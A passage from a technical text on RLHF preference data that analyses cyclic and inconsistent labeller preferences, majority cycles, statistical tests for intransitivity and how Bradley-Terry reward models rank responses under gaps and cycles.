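A labeller can give cyclic answers without making a mistake if they judge each pair on a different quality. They might prefer poem *a* to *b* for its rhyme, *b* to *c* for its wit, and *c* to *a* for its feeling, and give the same answers next week. Tversky reported similar stable cycles in choices between gambles in 1969, although later researchers who reanalysed such data disputed them. The evidence for language model outputs is indirect. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses a dataset of cyclic preferences, but the cycles are artificial,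 created by scoring outputs on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness and changing the quality from pair to pair. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) found that an AI judge had fewer cycles when it assessed one checklist item at a time, which suggests that mixed criteria cause some cycles. Some cycles remained, so mixed criteria can't be the only cause.

A third possibility is that the labeller has no settled view and forms one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A PRISM participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Preferences formed this way can be quite consistent within a session but change when the wording or the preceding examples change.

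Finally, the labeller may have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it. Another PRISM participant gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical responses differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to a lack of opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. They report that the type of content strongly predicted the cause, but they had used the content to assign the cause. Their classifications are plausible readings that nobody has checked with the labellers themselves.

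Repeating a full set of comparisons would separate these causes much better. The table shows what four idealised labellers would do if they compared three responses in all three pairs, then did so again later.

| Labeller | Same answer on retest | Cyclic triads | Chance that a cycle recurs in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a ranking, errs on one pair in five | 68% | 16% | 11% |
| Judges each pair by its largest difference, as in the poem example | 100% | 100% | 100% |
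| Forms a new, unrelated ranking in each session | 50% | 0% | no cycles to recur |
| Has no opinion and answers at random | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Retest agreement and a count of cycles can together distinguish the last two labellers. Retest agreement alone can't, and a single count of cycles doesn't show whether they come from mistakes or from a stable habit of switching criteria. If 100 labellers each compared five responses in all ten pairs, and made independent errors on one pair in five, they would produce about 160 cyclic triads, of which about 17 should reappear unchanged in a second session. A much larger number of repeated cycles would be hard to explain as independent error.

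Further changes to the questions would narrow down the causes. Asking about rhyme, wit and feeling separately should remove cycles that come from switching criteria. Rewording the prompt should affect preferences formed on the spot more than settled ones. Swapping the two responses exposes a labeller who always picks the one on the left and would otherwise pass a retest perfectly. A "no preference" button lets people say they have no opinion. Repeating each pair dozens of times, as Chawla and colleagues did with models, is less practical with people, who get bored and remember their earlier answers.

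None of these checks detects a labeller who consistently answers a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of people who read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each could have a stable ranking with no cycles, so the developer would have to ask them what they took the word to mean.

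## What can pooled comparisons reveal about the individuals behind them?

Training data for reward models usually leave out the labellers' names, so developers can only draw conclusions about individuals from the pooled win rates. A majority cycle in those rates is not evidence that any labeller's own preferences are cyclic. Developers can learn a little more from the sizes of the majorities, and much more from a second or third answer by the same person.

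### McGarvey's theorem

The Condorcet paradox shows that people with consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that they can produce any pattern of majorities. Whichever response is chosen as the winner of each pair, and however many cycles result, some group of labellers with strict rankings would produce exactly those majorities.

The proof builds the group two labellers at a time. To make *a* beat *b* among four responses, it adds one labeller who ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and another who ranks them *d*, *c*, *a*, *b*. Both prefer *a* to *b* but they disagree about the other five pairs, so together they add two votes to *a*'s lead over *b* and leave every other margin unchanged. Doing the same for all six pairs takes 12 labellers, and the chosen winner of each pair gets 7 of the 12 votes. Nine responses take 72 labellers, and each winner gets 37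 votes. If the group needs an odd number of members, one more labeller with any ranking can join, because a single vote can't overturn a lead of two.

Curello and Sinander (2020) use the theorem in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, a study of committees that vote on pairs of options. They note that the same majorities would arise if every member's own preferences matched the whole majority pattern, including any cycles. Any list of majority winners could therefore come from members with consistent preferences, and a list that contains a cycle could also come from members who all have cyclic preferences.

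### How likely are majority cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. The theorem depends on their assumption that labellers rank responses as in the Plackett-Luce model, with a positive weight for each response. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which voting theorists call impartial culture.

If three labellers rank three responses at random (impartial culture), 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6 per cent, produce a majority cycle. The figure rises towards 8.8 per cent as the number of labellers grows. Adding responses has a much larger effect because it creates many more triads. When three labellers rank nine responses at random, an average of 4.7 of the 84 triads have cyclic majorities. With 50 responses, the average is about 1,090.

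A Condorcet winner becomes correspondingly rare. Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that under impartial culture its probability falls to zero as responses are added, and May proved it in 1971. Liu and colleagues extend the result to unequal weights, provided that the weights stay within fixed bounds. For an odd number of labellers *m*, they find that the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to

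$$n^{\,1 - 2m/(m+1)}.$$

With three labellers this is 1/√*n*, so going from 100 responses to 10,000 makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely.

The bounds on the weights are reasonable for many similar answers from one language model, but less so if some answers are excellent and others are gibberish. Even modest differences in quality make cycles less common. The chance that three labellers produce a majority cycle over three responses is 5.6 per cent with equal weights, but 2.5 per cent with weights of 4, 2 and 1.

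Under this model, adding labellers instead of responses makes the cycles disappear, because the win rates in the whole population follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A reward model can therefore represent the population perfectly, and the cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people in it. That weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models can't represent human preferences. The theorem is more relevant to a developer who must satisfy one particular panel. A population could have a majority cycle of its own, as the three factions in the Condorcet paradox do, but a developer would need evidence of such factions, which random rankings don't provide.

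### A test that can prove individual cycles

The sizes of the majorities, unlike the winners alone, can be used to test for individual cycles. In a population of rankings, the three win rates around a cycle can't add up to more than 2, a limit that the earlier three-labeller example exceeded. The table shows how many of the statements *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a* each kind of labeller agrees with.

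| Labeller | Statements agreed with |
|---|---|
| Ranks *abc*, *bca* or *cab* | 2 |
| Ranks *acb*, *bac* or *cba* | 1 |
| Has the cycle *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* | 3 |
| Has the reverse cycle | 0 |

The sum of the three win rates is the average of this count, so a population of rankings has a lower limit as well:

$$1 \le P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c) + P(c \succ a) \le 2.$$

Three rates of 0.7 add up to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. The excess over 2 also gives the minimum share of labellers who are inconsistent. If a share *f* of the population has the cycle, the sum can be at most 2(1 − *f*) + 3*f* = 2 + *f*, so a sum of 2.1 means at least 10 per cent of the population has the cycle.

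Many majority cycles pass the test. For example, three rates of 0.6 form a cycle, but their sum is 1.8, which is between 1 and 2. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses the same rates as an example of choices that fit a mixture of rankings, and notes that for three options these inequalities are the only ones to check. Whenever the sum is in this range, some mixture of rankings produces exactly those rates, so no analysis of the three numbers could prove that any individual's preferences are cyclic.

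Checking every set of three responses is enough to tell whether a mixture of rankings could produce the win rates, as long as there are no more than five responses. With six or more, the win rates must also satisfy other inequalities. The win rates that mixtures of rankings can produce form a shape called the linear ordering polytope, which has one corner for each ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* studies seven moral principles, so it works directly with the polytope's 5,040 corners.

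Passing the test doesn't show that labellers are consistent. If half of them have the cycle and half have its reverse, all three rates are 0.5 and their sum is 1.5, which passes the test even though every labeller is inconsistent.

Failing the test by a small amount may also mean little, because the developer has only estimates of the rates. If separate random samples of labellers answer the three pairs, each pair needs about 180 answers before a sum of 2.1 is significantly above 2 at the 5 per cent level. MultiPref has four per pair. If the same people answer all three pairs and the data show who gave each answer, the developer can count the cycles directly.

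### What can push the sum past 2?

The noise that Bradley-Terry assumes cannot produce a cycle in which each response is more likely than not to beat the next. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the standard derivation of the model in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A labeller perceives each response's score plus a random error, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and prefers the response with the higher total. The chance that one response wins is then exactly the logistic function of the difference in scores, so the response with the higher score is always more likely to win.

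If we draw one error for each of the three responses and add it to that response's score, the three totals can be put in order, so each draw gives a ranking. The Bradley-Terry win rates are therefore those of a population of rankings, and their sum around a cycle can't exceed 2. A labeller who makes new errors for every comparison may well give cyclic answers, but has the same win rates and so the same limit. The argument holds for any error distribution, even if the errors are correlated across responses.

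Mistakes made at the same rate on every pair can't push the sum above 2 either. A labeller who ranks the poems *abc* and errs on one comparison in five has rates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. The sum can exceed 2 only if the mistakes are concentrated on the comparison between *a* and *c*. If the labeller errs on that pair a fifth of the time and never on the other two, the sum is 2.2. This is unlikely if people mostly err on close calls, because *a* and *c* are the furthest apart, but it could happen if *c* contains a false claim that looks convincing only next to *a*. A sum above 2 from one population therefore proves that some people would give cyclic answers, but not that they would stand by them.

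As the three-labeller example showed, using different labellers for each pair can push the sum above the limit even when everybody is consistent. Suppose half the labellers rank the poems *abc* and half rank them *cab*. Everyone prefers *a* to *b*, half prefer *b* to *c*, and half prefer *c* to *a*, so the sum is 2. If the first group supplies 80 per cent of the answers on *b* and *c*, and the second group supplies 80 per cent on *c* and *a*, the sum becomes 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The developer would conclude that at least 60 per cent of labellers have a cycle, although none do. Assigning labellers to pairs at random prevents this, unless they can skip the pairs they find hard.

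### Tversky's gamblers

The same test applies to one person who answers the same questions many times, with each occasion treated as a separate labeller. Psychologists have argued about such data since Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, in which he asked people to choose between pairs of these five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
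| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, without a number. Neighbouring gambles look about equally likely to win, so he expected people to choose the larger prize and prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and so on. The difference in chances between *a* and *e* is easy to see, so he expected people to prefer *e* to *a*. After a screening session, he picked eight of 18 students, favouring those who seemed likely to choose this way, and had each of them choose between the gambles in every pair 20 times over several weeks.

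People often change their answer to a repeated question, so Tversky defined preferring one gamble to another as choosing it at least half the time. He then tested for weak stochastic transitivity. As *Models for Paired Comparison Data* defines it, someone who chooses *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, each at least half the time, must also choose *a* over *c* at least half the time. Tversky concluded that some of his participants violated this condition in the way he had predicted.

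But a violation is only a majority cycle among one person's answers. Someone who holds each of the three rankings in the Condorcet paradox equally often violates the condition without ever holding a cyclic preference.

In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain Tversky's data and the data from more than 20 other studies of supposedly intransitive people and animals. They found that it largely could, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was still lacking. Small samples make such evidence hard to get. With 20 answers per pair, the three choice rates around a cycle would have to add up to about 2.3 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Rates of 14 out of 20 on each pair add up to only 2.1, so they would not be enough.

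Later evidence is mixed. *Risky decision making* (2016) agrees that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced Tversky's data, and adds that recent attempts to repeat the experiment did not reproduce his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications that found many individuals predictably violating weak stochastic transitivity. A model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time fitted most participants' choices very well.

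This review doesn't refute Regenwetter and colleagues, because a mixture of rankings can still produce a predictable violation of weak stochastic transitivity. It does give a reason to doubt that moods are the whole explanation. A mixture allows Tversky's pattern and many others, whereas comparing one attribute at a time predicts that pattern specifically. The mixture test can also miss cycles, since a person who has a cycle one week and its reverse the next will pass. The reanalysis shows that the old evidence for cyclic individuals is weak, but it doesn't show that people are transitive. To settle the question, researchers need to know which answers a person gave together in one session, and win rates don't record that.

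### Indifferent or divided?

Pooled rates hide more than cycles, because very different populations can produce the same win rate even on one pair of responses. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly how different those populations can be. The table applies their model to three populations in which *a* beats *b* 70 per cent of the time.

| Population | Two different labellers disagree | One labeller, asked twice, disagrees | "No preference", if available |
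|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards *a* and picks it 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick *a*, 30% always pick *b* | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick *a*, 60% have no preference and toss a coin | 42% | 30% | 60% |

If each labeller answers only once, these populations look identical, however many people answer. A 50 per cent win rate could come from a population in which everyone is indifferent, or from one in which half firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other. The right remedy depends on the population. A developer might average out the noise in the first row, offer the two groups in the second row different models, and write better questions for the third.

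Asking each labeller the same question twice distinguishes the first two rows. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between how often two different labellers disagree and how often one labeller's two answers differ is half the variance of labellers' leanings, measured on a scale from −1 (always *b*) to 1 (always *a*). Repeating the question still doesn't distinguish the third row from a population in which half the labellers pick *a* 94.5 per cent of the time and the other half 45.5 per cent, but adding a "no preference" button does.

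The repeated answers must also be independent of one another once the labeller's leaning is accounted for. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Saravanan and colleagues' worst-case guarantee requires about 61,000 single answers and 15,000 repeated ones to classify one pair correctly with 95 per cent confidence, when each quantity is at least 0.1 from its threshold. In their simulations, 512 single answers per pair and at most 64 of each other kind of answer were enough to classify most cases, but they generated all the data from the model itself.

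### What two comparisons, or the best of three, can recover

No developer could collect that much data on every pair, so other researchers assume that responses share features. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use the same kind of model as Dai and Fleisig, in which a labeller's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features. Each labeller has their own list of weights, β, and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. They aim to learn how β varies across the population.

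They prove that one comparison per labeller isn't enough. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has −β. If the first group picks *y* over *y′* with probability σ(*t*), the second does so with probability σ(−*t*) = 1 − σ(*t*). The average probability of picking *y* is then one half for every pair of responses to every prompt. A population with no preferences gives the same result, so more labellers or more pairs don't help.

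Suppose wit is the only feature, and poems *a*, *b* and *c* have wit scores of 1, 0 and −1. In a divided population, half the labellers give wit a weight of 2 and the other half give it a weight of −2.

| Question for each labeller | Indifferent population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Is *a* better than *b*? | 50% say yes | 50% say yes |
| Compare *a* with *b*, then *b* with *c* | 50% pick the wittier poem twice or the less witty poem twice | 79% do so |
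| Which of the three is best? | 33% pick *b* | 12% pick *b* |

Either of the last two questions distinguishes the populations, because the divided labellers rarely choose the middle poem. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three responses from each labeller can reveal the whole distribution of β, given unlimited labellers and enough variety in the responses. They also suggest that no finite number of binary comparisons per person is enough. But their proof covers only one comparison per person, and the second row of the table shows that two comparisons separate the populations in their example.

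Under a similar model, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that two comparisons per person are enough in general to reveal the entire distribution of weights in the population. One comparison per person reveals only the average weights, unless labellers answer only when their preference is strong, in which case it also reveals the entire distribution.

These results need strong assumptions. The developer has to know the relevant features and be able to write a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of them. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* also assumes that everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody cares more in total than anybody else. This assumption explains an apparent contradiction with *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which states that nobody can learn the population's average reward from anonymous comparisons.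 Without the assumption, the average cannot be learned, because if 60 per cent of people prefer *a*, the rate is the same whether they prefer it slightly or passionately. Fixing the length removes this ambiguity, because someone who cares a lot about wit must then care less about rhyme, and will show it in answers to other questions.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, drop the known features and assume that people's rewards for the responses follow a joint normal distribution. Under this assumption, someone who likes one rhyming poem may be more likely to enjoy another. Pairwise win rates can't reveal these correlations. For example, if all the average rewards are equal, every rate is 50 per cent whatever the correlations are. People's choices of the best of three responses are enough to recover both the averages and the correlations,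 up to a choice of scale.

Their proof uses an identity that works without the normal distribution when there are only three responses. The people who rank *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* are those who prefer *b* to *c*, minus those who think *b* is the best of the three:

$$P(a \succ b \succ c) = P(b \succ c) - P(b \text{ is best}).$$

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and the shares of people holding each ranking sum to one, so five of the shares are independent. The win rates supply three numbers and the best-of-three choices supply two more, which is exactly enough to determine the shares. With four responses there are 23 independent shares, but the best choices from every possible pair, trio and foursome supply only 17 numbers, so the rest must come from an assumption such as normality.

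Developers who collect a best-of-three choice often lose this information by recording the choice as two comparisons, the winner over each loser, and pooling them. In the wit example, 44 per cent of the divided population choose *a* as best and 12 per cent choose *b*. The pooled record would show *a* beating *b* 79 per cent of the time, although the two poems are evenly matched when labellers compare them directly. *b* looks much worse than it is because many people rank it second.

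### When the labellers may have cycles

In all these models, each labeller's underlying preferences form a ranking, and the methods may give misleading answers if that is wrong. Suppose every labeller has the cycle *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* and picks at random when asked for the best of the three. The identity above then assigns a share of 2/3 to each of three rankings and −1/3 to each of the other three. A share can't be negative, so the problem is obvious here, but a few cyclic labellers among many consistent ones would distort the shares without making any of them negative.

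Two comparisons from one person can't show a cycle, but two from each of many people can still reveal how common cycles are. Assign each labeller two of the three pairs at random, and note whether both answers go the same way round the circle, either with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* or against it. A labeller with a cycle always answers the same way round. A labeller with a ranking does so on only one of the three possible combinations of pairs. For instance, someone who ranks the poems *abc* goes with the circle on *a* and *b* and on *b* and *c*, but against it on *a* and *c*. If a share *s* of all labellers answer the same way round, the share with a cycle in either direction is

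$$c = \frac{3s - 1}{2}.$$

When everyone has a ranking, *s* is 1/3 and *c* is 0, and when everyone answers by coin toss, *s* is 1/2 and *c* is 1/4, as it should be. Unlike the sum of the win rates, this formula still detects the cycles when half the population has the cycle and the other half has its reverse. It assumes that a labeller's answer to one pair doesn't depend on which other pair they saw.

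Asking each labeller only two of the three questions is an inefficient way to estimate the share who have a cycle. If that share is 1 per cent, a standard error of one percentage point requires about 5,000 labellers, compared with only about 100 if each answers all three.

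## What happens when one reward score is fitted to such a profile?

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single score, no matter how much labellers disagree about it or how many pairs they never saw. Most of the consequences for a profile with gaps and cycles follow from one equation.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Take a single prompt and let every response have its own score, unconstrained by the others. As before, *N*(*y*, *y′*) is the number of comparisons in which *y* beat *y′*. Write *T*(*y*, *y′*) for the total number of comparisons between the two. Fitting minimises

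$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq y'} N(y,y') \,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Since the derivative of log σ(*t*) is 1 − σ(*t*), this means that for every response *y*

$$\sum_{y'} N(y,y') = \sum_{y'} T(y,y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that *y* won, and the right side is the number that the fitted scores predict it would win against the same opponents. Fitting therefore matches each response's total wins, but not necessarily its record against any particular opponent.

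In the earlier example with three labellers and 11 comparisons, *a* and *b* each won four of their six comparisons. They met each other three times, and each met *c* twice and *d* once, so their equations are the same and they get the same score. If *c* has a score of 0, the fit gives 1.46 to both *a* and *b*, and −0.50 to *d*. Two of the three labellers preferred *a* to *b*, but *b* did better against *c*, which made their win totals equal.

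### Equal coverage gives the Borda ranking

Suppose labellers have compared every pair equally often. Dividing the equation by that number gives

$$\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y') = \sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

The left side is the Borda score of *y*, the sum of its win rates against all opponents. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself, turns the right side into *f*(*r*(*y*)), where *f*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all responses *z*. This function is the same for every response and always increases with *t*, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, and the Borda result in this form to Anderson and colleagues in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2024.

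The Borda ranking can differ from the majority's. Suppose six of ten labellers rank three poems *abc* and four rank them *bca*. Poem *a* beats each rival by six votes to four, but its Borda score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while *b* scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The fitted model therefore ranks *b* first and predicts that *a* would beat *b* only 42 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of the labellers prefer *a* to *b*.

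Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. Every labeller ranks *b* first or second, and four of them rank *a* last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Later training can also magnify a small lead. In the idealised version of reinforcement learning, the language model's odds of producing *b* instead of *a* increase by a factor of e^(0.31β), where β measures how hard the developer optimises. The factor is 1.4 at β = 1 and about 21 at β = 10.

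The Borda result fails when some pairs have more comparisons than others. The table uses the same ten labellers' win rates and varies only how often the developer asks about *a* and *b*.

| Comparisons of *a* with *b*, relative to each other pair | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally many | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Twice as many | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Four times as many | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0 |

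The top poem changes even though nobody's preferences do. If the Bradley-Terry formula described these labellers correctly, the choice of pairs wouldn't affect the ranking, because the true scores would satisfy the equation for any number of comparisons per pair. With limited data, the choice of pairs affects the precision of the scores whether or not the formula is correct.

The fitted ranking also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose the language model writes three near-copies of *a*, and labellers split evenly between any two versions. If every pair is compared equally often, *b* now loses to four poems by six votes to four and wins every vote against only one, so all four versions of *a* overtake it. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. The developer must then decide how to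 measure closeness.

### When no finite scores exist

The equation has no solution if a response has won all its comparisons, because σ is always below 1, so the predicted number of wins is below the actual number for any finite scores. Raising that response's score always lowers the loss further.

In the comparison graph, each response is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser. In general, finite best-fitting scores exist, and are unique apart from an added constant, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every response to every other.

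Suppose a group of responses has never lost to a response outside it. Raising all the group's scores by the same amount leaves predictions within the group unchanged and makes its wins over outside responses more probable. If it has any such wins, raising the scores always lowers the training loss, so the loss has no minimum. If it has none, nobody has compared the group with the rest, and their relative position is arbitrary. If instead every group has lost to some outside response, the training loss from that defeat grows without limit as the group's scores rise above the rest, so the best scores must be finite.

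In the three-labeller example, response *d* has a finite score only because of its single win, labeller 2's *d* ≻ *c*. Without that answer, *d*'s score would fall towards minus infinity.

Scores are finite only if the data contains enough disagreement or cycles. Most feedback data fails this condition when each prompt is taken separately. A single comparison fails it, and so does one labeller's ranking of nine responses, because the top response never loses.

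In practice, the reward model's scores stay finite because the network shares parameters across prompts and because developers stop training early or penalise large scores. A penalty of (λ/2)Σ*r*(*y*)² adds λ*r*(*y*) to the right side of the equation. The ranking still follows Borda when coverage is equal, but when coverage has gaps, the penalty can determine a response's rank. For example, a response that nobody has compared gets a score of 0, the average, and so ranks above every response with a negative score.

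Theorists can avoid the problem by considering only the ranking that the scores produce. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) accepts any ranking that scores can produce while bringing the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value.

### What a cycle costs

No scores can reproduce the Condorcet paradox, but one can calculate how far the best ones fall short. Its three win rates of 2/3 are odds of two to one, so a perfect fit would need

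$$r(a)-r(b) = r(b)-r(c) = r(c)-r(a) = \log 2 \approx 0.693.$$

The three score differences always sum to 0 because each score is added once and subtracted once, but the log odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

The best fit gives all three responses the same score. Each then has a predicted win rate of 1/2 against both rivals, which matches the average of its true win rates, 2/3 and 1/3. The loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A model that predicted the true rates would have an unavoidable loss of 0.637, so the cycle adds about 0.057 nats per comparison. This increase is only 9 per cent, but the model is wrong by 17 percentage points on every pair, and its scores are the same as if everybody were indifferent.

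The single-score constraint adds much more loss when the cycle comes from a single labeller. If all three rates are 1, the best scores are still equal and the loss is still 0.693, but a model without the constraint could reduce it to 0.

The log-odds can fail to add up even without a majority cycle. If *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *a* beats *c*, each at a rate of 2/3, the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit all three rates, because the first two imply that *a* beats *c* at odds of four to one rather than two to one. The best-fitting scores still put the responses in the right order, and the mismatch raises the loss by only about 0.006 nats per comparison, roughly a tenth of the increase from the cycle.

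### One label per pair

RLHF works well in practice, even though Bradley-Terry fitting can ignore majorities. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theorem about profiles that have exactly one label per pair. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the number of rivals it beats, and ranking by Borda score matches the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by their pairwise majority victories. A Condorcet winner among *n* responses has *n* − 1 victories and every other response has at most *n* − 2, so it comes first. If the labels form a ranking, the fitted scores reproduce it.

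The published proof starts from an equation that holds only when the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. With one label per pair, a Condorcet winner has never lost a comparison, so no finite scores minimize the loss, and the proof doesn't cover the case that matters most. The gap is easy to repair. If the winner's score is equal to or below a rival's, the loss on that comparison is at least log 2. Raising the winner's score far enough removes nearly all the loss on its comparisons without affecting comparisons among the other responses. Any scores whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible value therefore put the winner first. The winner also comes first when a quadratic penalty on the scores is added.

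The theorem requires exactly one label for every pair, but developers usually have at most one. Its proof gives every pair the same total weight, so it doesn't cover data with missing pairs. The repaired argument allows some missing pairs because it requires only that the winner has been compared with each rival.

The Copeland ranking, however, depends on complete coverage. Suppose labellers report only *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *b* ≻ *d*. Poem *b* has two wins and *a* has one, but the fitted scores put *a* above *b*, which matches the only comparison between them. Here the fit seems more sensible than counting wins.

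The theorem rarely applies to sparse feedback, because labellers have seldom compared any one response with all its rivals. If one labeller ranks all the responses to a prompt, as InstructGPT's labellers did, the theorem implies only that the reward model will learn that labeller's ranking. If the labels form a cycle, *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a*, the labels on each pair are unanimous but all three responses get the same score. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that one-label fitting fails unanimity for this reason.

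### Does one label show what the majority wants?

A Condorcet winner in the labels may not be the population's Condorcet winner. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one response to each of its eight rivals. If a different randomly chosen person judges each pair, the chance that the response wins all eight comparisons is 0.6⁸, or 1.7 per cent. Even with 90 per cent support in each comparison, the chance is only 43 per cent.

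A more serious problem is that a useful reward model doesn't learn separate scores for every prompt. Suppose 1,000 prompts are so similar that the network gives each of the poems *a*, *b* and *c* the same score on all of them, and one random labeller judges each pair for each prompt. If 60 per cent of the population rank the poems *abc* and 40 per cent *bca*, about 600 of the 1,000 labels will favour *a* over *b*, about 600 will favour *a* over *c*, and all will favour *b* over *c*. The fit is then the same as it was for the ten labellers, with *b* on top. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation of why RLHF works, since collecting one label per pair gives the Copeland ranking if the model treats each prompt separately, but approaches the Borda ranking if it generalises across prompts.

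Xiao and colleagues themselves call its good behaviour "largely incidental", a result of developers not paying for second opinions. For developers who do collect several labels, they recommend replacing them with the majority's verdict:

$$L_{\text{maj}}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq y'} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y \succ y') > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\, \log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

The bracket counts as 1 if *y* won a majority and 0 otherwise. On the ten labellers' rankings, *a* now has two victories, *b* one and *c* none, so *a* comes first. For complete profiles without tied majorities, this method provably satisfies unanimity, follows a majority ranking if there is one, and puts first any Condorcet winner or any response that most labellers rank first. The theorem doesn't extend to missing pairs, because they have no majority.

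The majority of a few labels is only an estimate of what most people prefer. If 60 per cent of people prefer *a*, a majority of three random labellers will prefer *a* 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 will 85 per cent of the time. A developer would need nearly 50 independent labels per pair to have an even chance of getting all eight comparisons right in the earlier example. Xiao and colleagues list the need for many more labels as their method's main limitation.

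### What majority labels discard

Majority labels treat a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference alike. Suppose there are two responses and 60 per cent of people prefer *a*. Ordinary fitting gives *a* a lead of log 1.5, or 0.41. A language model that produces responses in proportion to e^*r*, where *r* is the reward score, will then give *a* 60 per cent of the time. Majority labels record only that *a* won, so fitting increases its lead without limit and the model learns to give *a* every time.

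Later in their paper, Xiao and colleagues use the same percentages to argue that a model that always gives the majority's choice is unfair to the minority. They propose that a model should match the win rates whenever some set of scores can, and they call this property preference matching. Ordinary fitting has this property, but their majority-label method does not.

When no scores can match the win rates, one proposal is to weight the comparisons by how many labellers rank each response first. This requires a first choice from each labeller, but a labeller whose preferences form a cycle may not have one, and a labeller who has seen only two responses can't supply one.

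Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already convert votes to majority labels and treat the vote shares as noise. A developer could instead keep the majority label and the vote counts and choose between them later.

### Do richer representations help?

So far, we have assumed that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes a score from it. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* studies how this constraint affects the fit.

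Let *P* be the true win rate for a pair and *P*_φ the average win rate over all pairs that the embedding φ can't distinguish from it. The excess loss, beyond that of a model which knows every *P*, splits exactly into two parts:

$$L(r) - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(P \,\|\, P_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(P_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

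Here Δ*r* is the difference between the two scores, and *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) is the extra loss from predicting *q* when the true probability is *p*. The embedding loss is the loss from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost measures how badly the remaining win rates fit any set of scores.

The paper illustrates this with the 2/3 cycle. Suppose the embedding has one yes-or-no feature, which *a* and *c* share and *b* lacks. The average win rates are then all 1/2, and equal scores fit them perfectly, so the agreement cost is 0. The embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison. Adding a second feature that separates *a* from *c* lets the embedding represent the cycle. The embedding loss then falls to 0 and the agreement cost rises to 0.057, so the total is unchanged.

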